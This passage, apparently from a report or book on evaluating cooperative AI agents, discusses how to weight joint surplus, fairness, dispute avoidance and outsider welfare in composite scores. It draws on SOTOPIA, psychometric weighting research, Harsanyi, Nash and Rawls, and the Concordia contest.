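The best-prediction method gives outsider welfare a negative weight because agents with high game scores tend to harm outsiders. The resulting composite counts that harm as success, which makes it unsuitable for checking whether the game score measures cooperation. The reliability and average-correlation methods don't use the game scores, but they also make the test look better by reducing the weight on outsider welfare.

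Even with equal weights, how much each kind of outcome counts depends on how the tester divides up the list. Dailey's banks counted surpluses and shortages separately. If they had combined the two into one measure of cash errors, customer complaints would have been one of four criteria instead of five. A tester could similarly triple the nominal weight on disputes by listing deadlocks, retaliation and broken agreements as separate outcomes.

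Nagle prefers expert judgement, which at least begins with the relevance of each outcome. Its weakness, as Dailey points out, is that somebody has to decide how good the experts are. When several parties are involved, somebody also has to decide whose experts to use.

### When equal nominal weights have unequal effects

Nominal and effective weights differ in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of social skills in language models. Models played characters with private goals, such as selling a car for a good price or persuading a friend to confess to something. GPT-4 scored each character on seven dimensions, and the overall score was the plain average of those seven scores.

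Goal completion is scored from 0 to 10, relationship from −5 to 5, and social rules from −10 to 0. These different ranges don't affect the ranking, because each is ten points wide and moving a range up or down adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dimensions can still carry unequal weight if scores spread more widely within some ranges than others.

The table gives the average scores of the best and worst of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The last column gives each dimension's effective weight, calculated from all four models' averages. Each dimension's nominal weight is one seventh, or about 14%.

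| Dimension | Range | GPT-4 | MPT-30b-chat | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 4.10 | 35% |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 6.17 | 32% |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 2.11 | 16% |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 5% |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.2% |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.5% |

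Goal completion and believability account for about two thirds of the differences between the models. The social rules dimension, which includes obeying the law, has almost no influence. GPT-4 could have scored 2.6 points lower on it and still come first. The small negative figure for secrets means the models with better overall scores kept secrets slightly less well.

A low effective weight isn't always a flaw. Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline that agents should meet, so good behaviour scores zero and violations score below zero. If every model meets the baseline, these dimensions shouldn't affect the ranking. Adding a model that often broke the law would give them far more influence.

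The models may differ more than their scores suggest. When GPT-4 rated models, its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.71 on goal completion but only 0.22 on secrets, and it often gave higher scores than people did on both secrets and social rules. A lenient judge can make scores on a criterion vary less, which reduces that criterion's effective weight even if the formula stays the same.

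Later work uses the same framework. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) followed characters through a long series of interactions and found that six of the seven dimensions varied little between episodes. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) still reports the plain average of all seven. It gives the range for the financial dimension as 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5. This wouldn't change the ranking if the judge simply added 5 to each financial score.

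The same problem affects better-known rankings. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that a variable's declared importance often differed greatly from its actual influence. Because of correlations in the data, often no set of non-negative weights could achieve the declared importance.

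Standardizing the outcomes removes differences in spread, but correlations among the outcomes still affect how much each one counts in the composite. With equal weights in the game-score example, the composite correlates 0.73 with dispute avoidance but only 0.34 with outsider welfare. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes a correction that makes each outcome's correlation with the composite proportional to its intended weight. In this example, the corrected weights would be 1.12 for surplus, 0.53 for fairness, 0.39 for dispute avoidance and 1.28 for outsider welfare. Every outcome would then correlate 0.55 with the composite, and the game score's validity would fall from 0.26 to 0.20.

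If the weights are prices, there is a good reason not to adjust them for how much the agents differ on each outcome. A dispute that costs a hospital group 1,000 still costs 1,000 if its agents all have similar dispute rates, and raising the price to give disputes more influence would lead to bad purchases. Beauducel and Kock find it hard to see why anyone would let features of the data interfere with weights chosen on principle, and adjusting the weights does make more sense when people have said only that two outcomes should "count equally" and have no exchange rate in mind. A tester should therefore ask the people who set the weights whether they mean them as prices.

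### When equal weights are good enough

Many psychologists have concluded that careful weighting is rarely worth the effort. The mathematical basis is a theorem from Wilks's 1938 paper, *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. Wainer explains the theorem in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) as showing that almost any weighted combination of many positively correlated variables gives nearly the same predictions. The 1998 paper *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* applies this to performance criteria as well as hiring tests, and argues that changing the weights barely changes how people rank.

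The theorem works because positively correlated outcomes share much of their variation, so moving weight from one to another changes the composite little. Suppose all four outcomes correlate at 0.6 with one another, about what the corrected estimates for job performance would imply. If the weight on outsider welfare rises from 1 to 4, the new composite correlates at 0.96 with the original. With the weaker and partly negative correlations in the game-score example, the same change gives a correlation of only 0.77.

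Equal weights can even predict better than weights calculated from data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology graduate students. The predictors were an admissions test, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. Weights calculated from half of the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings in new cases. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, because they weren't fitted to accidental patterns in a small sample. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though only 23 students had comparable scores.

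Dawes recommends as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor before relying on calculated weights. By that standard, a tester with four outcomes would need 60 to 80 agents to use the best-prediction method, even if the method's definition of success were acceptable.

But these results are about combining predictors, and they don't fully apply to combining criteria. Dawes could check which weights better predicted the professors' ratings. Someone weighting fairness against outsider welfare has no further outcome to check the weights against, because any such outcome would itself be the criterion.

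Wainer's mathematical result is also weaker than it first seemed. He calculated that if the best weights for k unrelated predictors were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them with equal weights would reduce the share of the outcome's variance explained by less than k/96 on average, which is about 4 percentage points for four predictors. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, notes a later finding that the true loss is twice as large.

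Connolly also warns that positive correlations don't show that a composite measures the right thing. Two measures that correlate 0.71 may both closely track what the tester wants to measure, and their average would then correlate 0.91 with it. Or they may correlate only because the same irrelevant influence affects both, and their average would be worthless. For example, a halo effect in an AI judge's grades could make the weights seem unimportant by raising the correlations between the grades.

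Equal weights fail most clearly when options that do better on one outcome tend to do worse on another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that this is normal in real decisions. Once a buyer has eliminated every option that is worse than another in all respects, choosing among the rest necessarily involves trade-offs, even if the outcomes were positively correlated across the original options.

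For two outcomes with correlation ρ, where w and 1 − w are the weights that someone really wants, the correlation between the right composite and an equally weighted one is:

√[(1 + ρ) / (2 − 4(1 − ρ)w(1 − w))]

If one outcome should get three times the weight of the other and the two are unrelated, an equally weighted composite correlates 0.89 with the correctly weighted one, so equal weights do little harm. If the outcomes correlate −0.93 with each other, that figure falls to about 0.35. McClelland shows that in this second case, if the more important outcome should get more than 58% of the weight, ignoring the other is better than weighting them equally.

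When the Denver police chose ammunition, a bullet's ability to stop someone correlated −0.98 with its ability to avoid serious injury. When sellers collude on prices, their profits can be just as closely opposed to their customers' welfare. At a correlation of −0.98, a composite that weights the two outcomes equally would correlate only about 0.20 with a composite that gives one outcome three times the weight of the other.

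### Similar rankings can still give different validities

Even when outcomes go together and equal weights produce nearly the right ranking, they may give the wrong answer about a test. If two composites correlate ρ and a test correlates r with one of them, its correlation with the other can be anywhere in the range:

rρ ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − ρ²)]

If a test correlates 0.40 with one composite, its correlation with a second composite could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.67, even when the two composites correlate 0.95 with each other. Wilks's theorem is therefore more reassuring for someone choosing agents by their composite scores than for someone checking a test against those scores.

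If the game score's four validities stay the same but all the outcomes correlate 0.6 with one another, raising the outsider weight from 1 to 4 barely changes how the composite ranks the agents. The game score's validity still falls from 0.18 to 0, because the score was predicting the part of the composite that changed.

Murphy and Shiarella (1997), in *Implications of the multidimensional nature of job performance*, simulated how much the choice of weights could matter in hiring. They combined tests of cognitive ability and personality to predict a composite of how well people did their own tasks and how much they helped the organization in other ways. As the weights on the tests and on the two kinds of performance varied, 95% of the validity coefficients fell between 0.20 and 0.78.

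The effective weights on performance explained 34% of the variation in those coefficients, so the definition of good performance was one important influence among others. Murphy and Shiarella conclude that how well a test works depends on how an organization defines performance. Likewise, if an AI developer validates a cooperation test against its own composite, the result may not hold for a customer with different priorities.

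The weights can also affect who gets hired. Hattrup, Rock and Scalia (1997) shifted weight between task performance and wider contributions to the workplace in a simulation, and calculated how this would affect the weights on hiring tests and the percentage of minority applicants hired. An organization choosing AI agents could similarly calculate which agents it would deploy under several sets of weights before choosing a set.

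With few agents, sampling error may matter more than the weights. With 20 agents, the 95% interval for the game score's equal-weight validity of 0.26 runs from −0.21 to 0.63, much wider than the range of 0 to 0.37 produced by changing the outsider weight from 4 to 0. Making the interval as narrow as that range would take about 100 independent agents. More agents would narrow it further, but different outsider weights would still produce different validities.

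## How to trade joint surplus, fairness, dispute avoidance and outsider welfare

Two people who give outsiders different weights can disagree about a cooperation test even if they have perfect data on it. To settle this, they have to decide how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. The three invented agents below show how hard this can be. Each payoff is an average per dealing, compared with no deal, and the outsiders' payoff is the total for all outsiders.

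| Agent | First party | Second party | Outsiders | Joint surplus | Fairness | Disputes per 100 dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0.75 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | −9 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

Agent C is best or joint best on surplus, fairness and disputes, but more than half of what the parties gain comes at outsiders' expense, as in a cartel. Each of the three agents ranks first under some reasonable-sounding rule.

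| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two parties' payoffs | 12 | 10 | 16 | C |
| Add everyone's payoffs | 12 | 10 | 7 | A |
| Allow no loss to outsiders, then compare the worse-off party's payoff | 3 | 5 | fails | B |

### Dominance

Sometimes a tester can choose between agents without trading anything off. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, notes that dominance requires no weights or even numbers, only knowledge of which of two results is better. But it usually leaves several candidates. MacCrimmon compares three imaginary weapon systems on six attributes, such as range and accuracy, and none dominates another.

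The same is true of A, B and C. C has the highest surplus and the fewest disputes but is the worst for outsiders. B is fairer than A and has fewer disputes, but it produces less. If the tester hadn't recorded outsider welfare, C would dominate both of the others, and choosing it would seem to involve no value judgement, even though people can disagree about which outcomes to record.

### Adding everyone's payoffs

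When no agent dominates, the tester could add up the payoffs. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) argues for this from two assumptions about gambles. The first is that each person's judgements, and the overall judgement of what is best, follow *expected utility theory*, which values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The second is the *Pareto principle*: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

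Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why these assumptions lead to a sum. Their explanation uses fruit, but it works equally well with A's payoffs. Let V(9, 3) be the overall value of giving the first party 9 and the second party 3, and let V(0, 0) be zero. Now compare two bets on a coin:

- In the first bet, heads gives the parties 9 and 3, and tails gives them nothing.
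- In the second bet, heads gives the first party 9 and the second party nothing, while tails gives the second party 3 and the first party nothing.

Each party has a 50% chance of the same gain in both bets, so neither party has any reason to prefer one to the other. By the Pareto principle, the bets are therefore equally good overall. The first has an average value of ½V(9, 3), and the second has an average value of ½V(9, 0) + ½V(0, 3), so

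V(9, 3) = V(9, 0) + V(0, 3)

When a gamble affects only one party, the Pareto principle also requires the overall ranking to match that party's own. V(9, 0) must therefore equal the first party's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same holds for the second party, and the overall value is a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities.

The proof does not determine the weights. They are equal if people's well-being is comparable and it makes no difference who ends up in which position. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who has the same chance of being anyone. With equal weights, A scores highest, with 12.

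If an outsider's welfare instead counts w times as much as a party's, C scores 16 − 9w. It beats A only if w is less than 4/9, and B only if w is less than 2/3. Anyone who prefers C to A on these grounds must therefore believe that a loss to an outsider matters less than half as much as an equal gain to a party.

An agent may owe more to its client than to strangers, as a lawyer does, but this can't justify giving outsiders such a low weight while counting both parties fully, because the other party is also a stranger. If the first party is the client and everyone else has weight w, A scores 9 + 3w and C scores 8 − w, so A always wins. If the second party is the client, C wins when w is less than ½, so loyalty to a client can justify C only for the second party's agent.

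Harsanyi's argument also doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". If the tester applies it only to the two parties, it supports C. A sum that gives the two parties equal weight will favour A over B however unevenly A divides the gain.

Some critics reject the assumptions themselves. An agent might have a gain of 10 that it can't split, and could either give it to the first party or toss a coin to decide which party gets it. With equal weights, both choices have an expected total of 10, but many people would consider the coin toss fairer. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to argue that judgements about groups don't have to obey expected utility theory.

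### Multiplying the parties' gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed that two equally skilled, fully informed bargainers should expect the deal with the largest product of their gains. Each bargainer's gain is how much better off they are with the deal than without cooperating.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack swap possessions but have no money. The table shows what Bill gives Jack under three rules, assuming their gains are in comparable units and they can't use lotteries. Under all three rules, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife.

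| Rule | Bill hands over | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Book, whip, bat | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Largest product | Book, whip, bat, ball | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Best for whoever gains less | Book, whip, bat, ball, box | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

Nash's solution is the second row. When Bill hands over the ball, his gain falls by 2 and Jack's rises by only 1, but the product of their gains rises because Jack's gain was much smaller to begin with. If Bill also handed over the box, his gain would fall by another 4 and Jack's would rise by only 1, which would lower the product.

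Nash derived the product from a few conditions. The bargainers shouldn't choose a deal if another would give them both more. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the result. The result also can't depend on the units of either person's utility, since those units are arbitrary.

To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units in which the deal with the largest product gives each person 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the deal that gives each person 1, would have a product above 1. We can then add extra deals until the set is symmetrical, still with no sum above 2. From this larger set, the bargainers must choose the deal that gives them 1 each. Removing the extra deals doesn't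 change their choice, so they must choose the same deal from the original set.

If the bargainers can pay each other, and an extra unit of money is worth about the same to each of them however much they already have, the rule gives them equal profits. In the printing press sale, each would gain 20 at a price of 80. Payments can also resolve the conflict between A and B. If the first party pays the second 3 per dealing, A's payoffs become (6, 6), which is better for both than B's (5, 5). But a tester should credit A with this improvement only if the parties actually make the payment.

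Without payments, the products of the parties' gains are 27 for A, 25 for B and 64 for C. Nash's model contains only two people, so C's high score doesn't mean that he would have approved of a cartel that harms outsiders. Adding the outsiders as a third person doesn't work, because they gain nothing from A or B, which would make both products zero.

The tester could instead multiply together what each party has after the deal and the outsiders' total. If the two parties and the outsiders all start with 10, the products are 2,470 for A, 2,250 for B and 324 for C. If the outsiders start with 100 instead, C scores highest, with 29,484 against 24,700 for A. This is because multiplication responds to proportional changes, and the outsiders' loss of 9 under C is 90% of 10 but only 9% of 100. Giving the loss less weight may be right if the outsiders are rich, but a large group can have a large total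 even if everyone in it is poor.

Multiplying the parties' gains is most useful when the gains have no common unit. Suppose outcome A gives two parties gains of 9 and 3, and outcome B gives them 5 and 5. A has the higher sum (12 to 10) and the higher product (27 to 25). If the tester triples the second party's numbers, B has the higher sum (20 to 18), but A still has the higher product (81 to 75).

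A product can also favour balanced results that no weighted sum would choose. For example, three agents might leave the two parties with 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 4 and 4. One of the first two has the highest weighted average whatever the weights, but the third has the largest product. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) reports that when a Polish law required more openness about the weights in public tenders, the organizers found that they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive.

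If the same two parties deal repeatedly, they could alternate between the first two agents and average 5 each, which is better for both than 4. This is a good defense of sums for long relationships, but it doesn't help someone who deals with the 9-and-1 agent only once.

### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher John Rawls gave much stronger priority to people who have less. Under *maximin*, the best arrangement is the one in which the worst-off person does best. One argument for this view is that nobody has a claim to more than anyone else, so shares should start equal and become unequal only if the worst-off also benefit. Starting from B's equal payoffs of 5 and 5, a move to 9 and 6 would be acceptable, but a move to A's 9 and 3 would not, because the second party would end up with less.

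*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) defends maximin as a principle for distributing benefits without relying on maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls calls these "two very different things" and rejects the reading of maximin as extreme caution by people who don't know which position they will occupy.

Outsiders are the worst-off group under A, B and C, with payoffs of 0, 0 and −9. Maximin therefore rules out C but leaves A and B tied. *Leximin*, a common solution, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst off. The second party gets 3 under A and each party gets 5 under B, so leximin ranks B higher.

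Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* illustrates leximin with a choice between (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Leximin prefers the first, even though one person gives up 49 so that another can gain 1. By the same rule, B would still beat A if A gave the first party 9,000. Most people would probably find that excessive, at least for a single business deal. Rawls intended the principle for the basic institutions of a society.

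A milder approach is to give each extra unit less weight the more a person has already gained. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, because the utilities it adds reflect people's attitudes to gambles and may not rise in proportion to well-being. If the payoffs measure well-being and utility is its square root, A still comes out ahead, with √9 + √3 = 4.73 against 2√5 = 4.47 for B. If utility is −1/x, which gives much more priority to the worse off, B scores higher, with −0.40 against −0.44 for A.

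Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasize that this links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. For someone with an equal chance of being either party, A is a coin toss between 9 and 3, while B is a certain 5. A person who would take the coin toss for themselves has trouble explaining, within Harsanyi's framework, why B is better for the two parties.

Any form of priority also requires the tester to decide who is worse off. The party that gains less from a deal may be a bank and the party that gains more may be a street trader, which a log of payoffs won't show. If the tester looks at people's lives as a whole, A could be better for the worse-off party even though it gives that party the larger gain.

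### Floors and vetoes

A *floor* gives one outcome absolute priority only up to a minimum. With a floor of no loss to outsiders, the tester rejects C and then needs another rule to choose between A and B. The tester would choose B if the rule compares the worse-off party's payoff, and A if it compares joint surplus.

Floors are easy to use because they don't require exchange rates. But MacCrimmon points out that they give no credit for doing especially well. One of the three imaginary weapon systems takes only half an hour to deliver, against one hour and five hours for the others, but it drops out because it fails four other floors. The remaining two pass every floor, so the decision-maker has to raise one to choose between them. This flexibility also lets someone adjust the floors until a favourite wins.

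A more basic objection to a strict floor is that even a tiny breach outweighs any gain. If agent A gives each party 1,000 but leaves outsiders worse off by a total of 0.01, the tester must choose agent B, which meets the floor but gives each party only 5.

The best reply is that the parties can compensate outsiders for such a small loss. If they give the outsiders 0.01, the deal meets the floor and the parties keep almost all of their gain. If they chose C and paid outsiders the full 9, they would have 7 left, or 3.5 each. Both would be better off with B, so C is attractive to them only because outsiders bear the loss.

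The parties can't always compensate the outsiders they harm. The outsiders may be thousands of customers whom nobody can identify, or the harm may be an injury that money can't repair. Anyone who defends a floor on outsider welfare in these cases has to believe the parties have no right to impose the loss, whatever they gain. That is plausible for a serious injury but much less so for a trivial loss of money.

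Measurement error makes a floor of zero impractical. If the effect on outsiders varies between dealings with a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 dealings has a standard error of 0.5. An agent whose true average effect is zero would then fail half the time. Lowering the floor to −1 would reduce this to about 2%, but an agent whose true average effect is −1 would pass half the time. C would fail with either floor.

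The tester also has to choose whether the floor applies to average effects or individual losses. An agent that harms one neighbour by 50 and benefits another by 50 has an average effect of zero. If the aim is to protect each person, the floor has to apply to individual losses, which requires much more detailed records.

A steep penalty avoids the sudden jump at the floor. With a weight of 10 on outsiders' losses, C scores 16 − 90 = −74, while a loss of 0.01 lowers the score by only 0.1. The penalty leads to nearly the same decisions as a floor, except when the parties' gains are enormous. Supporters of a strict floor would object to this exception because a sufficiently profitable agent could do serious harm and still score highest.

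A *veto* lets the affected people decide whether to accept a loss. In the sale of the printing press, the parties could pay the five neighbours 30 for the noise and still have 10 left. But if each neighbour has a veto, any of them could demand the remaining 10, and the deal might collapse even though everyone could have gained. A floor with a fixed rate of compensation gives the neighbours less control but avoids this problem.

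### Fairness as a separate term

B can also beat A if the tester adds fairness to the composite. If fairness has weight k, A scores 12 + 0.75k and B scores 10 + k, so B wins when k is greater than 8. However, this method can give a higher score to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

For example, suppose a new agent, D, leaves the parties with 9 and 6 and doesn't affect outsiders. Both parties do better than they would with B. But D's fairness is only 0.9, so if k is 100, D scores 15 + 90 = 105, less than B's 110.

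Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that a related problem affects every rule that considers something other than people's well-being. An example is the principle that a punishment should fit the crime, whatever its effects. A deal between agents can illustrate their argument:

1. Two agents leave everyone equally well off, but one bargains honestly and the other lies about having a rival offer. Someone who values honesty for its own sake prefers the first.
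2. Now suppose that the deal made by the lying agent improves very slightly for everyone.
3. If the improvement is small enough, the person still prefers the honest agent. But everyone is now better off with the liar, so this preference violates the Pareto principle.

The third step assumes that a tiny increase in some good can't suddenly reverse the ranking. This is the main technical assumption in the proof.

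The theorem doesn't apply directly to evenness, which a tester calculates from the payoffs. B beat D because the tester added evenness to the total, and multiplying the two fixes the problem. For two parties with no losses, surplus × fairness equals half of the larger gain plus one and a half times the smaller gain. Any improvement for either party therefore raises the score, and an outcome that is worse for both can never rank higher. A scores 9, B scores 10 and D scores 13.5. C scores 16, or 7 after subtracting the outsiders' loss. B ranks above A because the formula gives the worse-off party more weight.

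Kaplow and Shavell's theorem shows that people who value fairness in itself can't always follow both their principle and the Pareto principle, but it doesn't show which they should give up. They may reasonably think that an extra penny for everyone doesn't make up for a lie. Or they could use fairness only to break ties between outcomes with the same total payoff. This rule never prefers an outcome that is worse for everyone, because even a tiny gain in total payoff outweighs any amount of fairness. That probably gives fairness too little weight for most people who care about honesty.

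Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a more technical criticism. They argued that the theorem covers a rule for a single society and needs further assumptions to show that every society must use the same rule. By analogy, a hospital group could weight the worse-off party more heavily when it buys medicines than when it buys furniture, for reasons unrelated to anyone's well-being, and still obey the Pareto principle in each market. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but considered this irrelevant, because people who care about fairness want it to count within each decision, and choosing a different rule for each market wouldn't satisfy them.

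The most useful reply for a tester is that recorded payoffs can differ from well-being. If the second party would hate to be deceived, an extra penny may not leave that party better off. A separate term for honesty can then stand in for the dislike that the payoffs miss. But if the tester has already included that dislike in the payoffs, adding the term counts it twice.

### When disputes deserve their own weight

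Double counting is even more likely with disputes. A's average joint surplus of 12 covers all 100 dealings. If the ten disputes produced nothing, the other 90 deals must have produced about 13.3 each, and the average already reflects the ten failures. A tester who subtracts another 13.3 for each dispute counts the lost deals twice. MacCrimmon warns of similar redundancy in a list that includes speed, distance and delivery time, since any two determine the third.

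This table starts from the sum of everyone's payoffs and subtracts an extra penalty for each dispute. If the penalty is too large, it can favour the cartel.

| Extra cost per dispute | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 50 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 | B |
| 80 | 4 | 6 | 7 | C |

C wins whenever the extra cost is above 60. It has no disputes, which isn't surprising because the parties have less to argue about when someone else pays for their gains.

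Penalizing disputes also rewards agents for letting themselves be exploited, as with the hospital agent that could raise its score by paying any price. An agent that leaves its own side with 1 and the other with 11 has the same total as A but no disputes, so any extra penalty for disputes ranks it above A. Other agents may then learn that they can demand almost everything from it.

Retaliation can prevent this. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, a player who exploits a cooperator earns 3 a round, while each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The table shows what two kinds of player can expect over ten rounds. The retaliator cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

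| Player | Own points against constant defection | Opponent's points from defecting | Opponent's points from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Retaliates | 9 | 12 | 20 |

A player gains by constantly defecting against the first player, but not against the second. Yet the first player has the better record on avoiding retaliation, because it never retaliates against a constant defector, while the second does so in nine of the ten rounds. *CoopEval* describes players who always cooperate as a kind of free rider, because they leave the burden of punishing defectors to others. It also cites evidence that earlier language models were unusually forgiving compared with people in this game. A tester who gives high marks for avoiding every dispute could therefore reward an existing weakness.

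The tester should give disputes their own weight when they cause losses, such as legal fees, that the other criteria don't include. The weight should equal those losses. If a dispute delays a hospital's supplies and harms patients, the tester should count that harm either in outsider welfare or in the weight on disputes, but not in both.

A separate weight is also useful when disputes occasionally lead to very large losses. If one dispute in 1,000 ends in a lawsuit costing 20,000, the average cost is 20 per dispute. A trial with only ten disputes has a 99% chance of including no such lawsuit, in which case the payoffs would not include this cost. Adding it reduces A's score to 10 and B's to 9, so A still scores higher.

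Some people would also object to a broken promise even if it harmed nobody. This objection is about fairness and applies only to the agent that broke the promise, so the tester needs to record who caused each dispute. Suppose A had ten disputes, all of which began when the other side broke an agreement, and B had five, all of which it caused by breaking promises. B has the better dispute rate but is less trustworthy.

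## Whose value judgements the weights express

People can agree on every fact about a set of disputes and still disagree about which ones matter, so more data won't settle whether a tester should count all of them or only the ones an agent caused.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* treats a choice in designing a measure as value-laden only if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Many choices in a test of cooperation meet both conditions, but choosing Fahrenheit over Celsius fails the second, as does recording an agent's profits in cents instead of dollars.

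### Judgements that come before the weights

A tester who records only whether the agents reached a deal counts the sale of the printing press at 90 as a success. One who records the seller's gain gets 30, one who adds the buyer's gain gets 40, and one who also subtracts the neighbours' loss gets 10. These testers disagree about which outcomes and whose payoffs count, though none of them has written down a weight. Leaving the neighbours out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, but readers are much less likely to notice the omission.

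The choice of fairness formula also affects how much an uneven price lowers the composite score, although it looks like a technical matter. By the usual formula, the price of 90 has a fairness of 0.75 and an even split has a fairness of 1. With the correction that lets fairness fall to zero, the price of 90 has a fairness of only 0.5. If fairness has a weight of 100 in the composite, the agents lose 25 points for the uneven price under the usual formula and 50 under the corrected one.

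Equal weights are also a value judgement, even when the criteria are measured in standard units, and they need as much justification as weights of three to one.

Gottfredson considers the choice of a job criterion a judgement about what an organization values, and points out that an employer may care about a worker's average performance, consistency, or share of work below an acceptable standard. Two purchasing agents could both save an average of 50 per deal, one by saving 50 every time and the other by saving 100 on half its deals and nothing on the rest. Researchers can measure this difference precisely, but the employer has to decide how much it matters.

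Gottfredson adds that people often negotiate the kind of performance to measure, because they seldom know what will best serve the organization's goals. But she assumes that there is one organization with goals to serve, and she treats workers, unions and regulators mainly as people who have to find the measure acceptable. The other party to a deal could reasonably demand a stronger role, since the deal is supposed to serve that party too.

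### Managers who weighted the same conduct differently

Even people with the same employer may value different things. In *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings* (2002), Rotundo and Sackett studied 504 managers from 15 organizations. Each manager read 34 short profiles of imaginary employees and rated their overall performance from 1 to 5. Each profile described how well the employee did the job's main tasks, how much they supported colleagues and the organization, and how much harm they did, such as by spreading rumours.

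Rotundo and Sackett then used regression to work out how much each kind of conduct influenced each manager's ratings. They sorted the managers into three groups, with these average weights in standard units:

| Group | Managers | Task performance | Helpfulness | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks mattered most | 54 | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| Tasks and harm mattered about equally | 417 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.53 |
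| Harm mattered most | 33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.68 |

An employee might be average in helpfulness but one standard deviation above average in both task performance and harmful conduct. The first group would rate this employee 0.31 standard deviations above average, the second about average, and the third 0.38 below. Which employer the managers worked for didn't explain the differences, and their age, gender, education and experience didn't consistently explain them either.

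These differences also affect whether a hiring test appears to work. If a test correlates 0.50 with task performance and is unrelated to everything else, it will correlate about 0.34 with ratings from the first group and 0.15 with ratings from the third. Rotundo and Sackett consider this a reason to check tests against several criteria instead of overall ratings.

Still, 83% of the managers fell into the middle group, so the study doesn't show that their values differ widely. Individual weights for task performance ranged from 0.02 to 0.79, but the standard deviation between managers was only 0.12. Each weight was estimated from so few profiles that its standard error is roughly 0.1, so much of the apparent disagreement could be noise. Rotundo and Sackett found more variation than chance would explain for most of the weights, but the most extreme estimates are probably exaggerated.

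A person's position can also influence the weights. Lievens, Conway and De Corte (2008), in *The relative importance of task, citizenship and counterproductive performance to job performance*, gave similar profiles to 612 nurses, recruiters and sales representatives in Belgium, about half of them supervisors. Task performance accounted for 39% of the explained variation in supervisors' ratings and 36% in colleagues' ratings, while helpfulness accounted for 31% and 34%. Colleagues seem to care slightly more than supervisors about getting help. The gap might be much larger between a buyer and a seller, who stand to gain money from different weights.

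### How the Concordia Contest classified cooperation

Some researchers have tried to measure cooperation without weighing one person's gain against another's. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2, so the teams competed on the software they built around it.

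The agents took part in five kinds of simulated social situation. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, workers decided whether to strike, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some runs most characters used the submitted agent, while in others only a minority did and had to adapt to characters that behaved differently.

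Smith and colleagues propose a scoring method in which the designers first divide the possible strategies in each situation into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. The score then depends on the share of agents that play jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues say this lets them "sidestep many well-known problems involving interpersonal comparisons of welfare".

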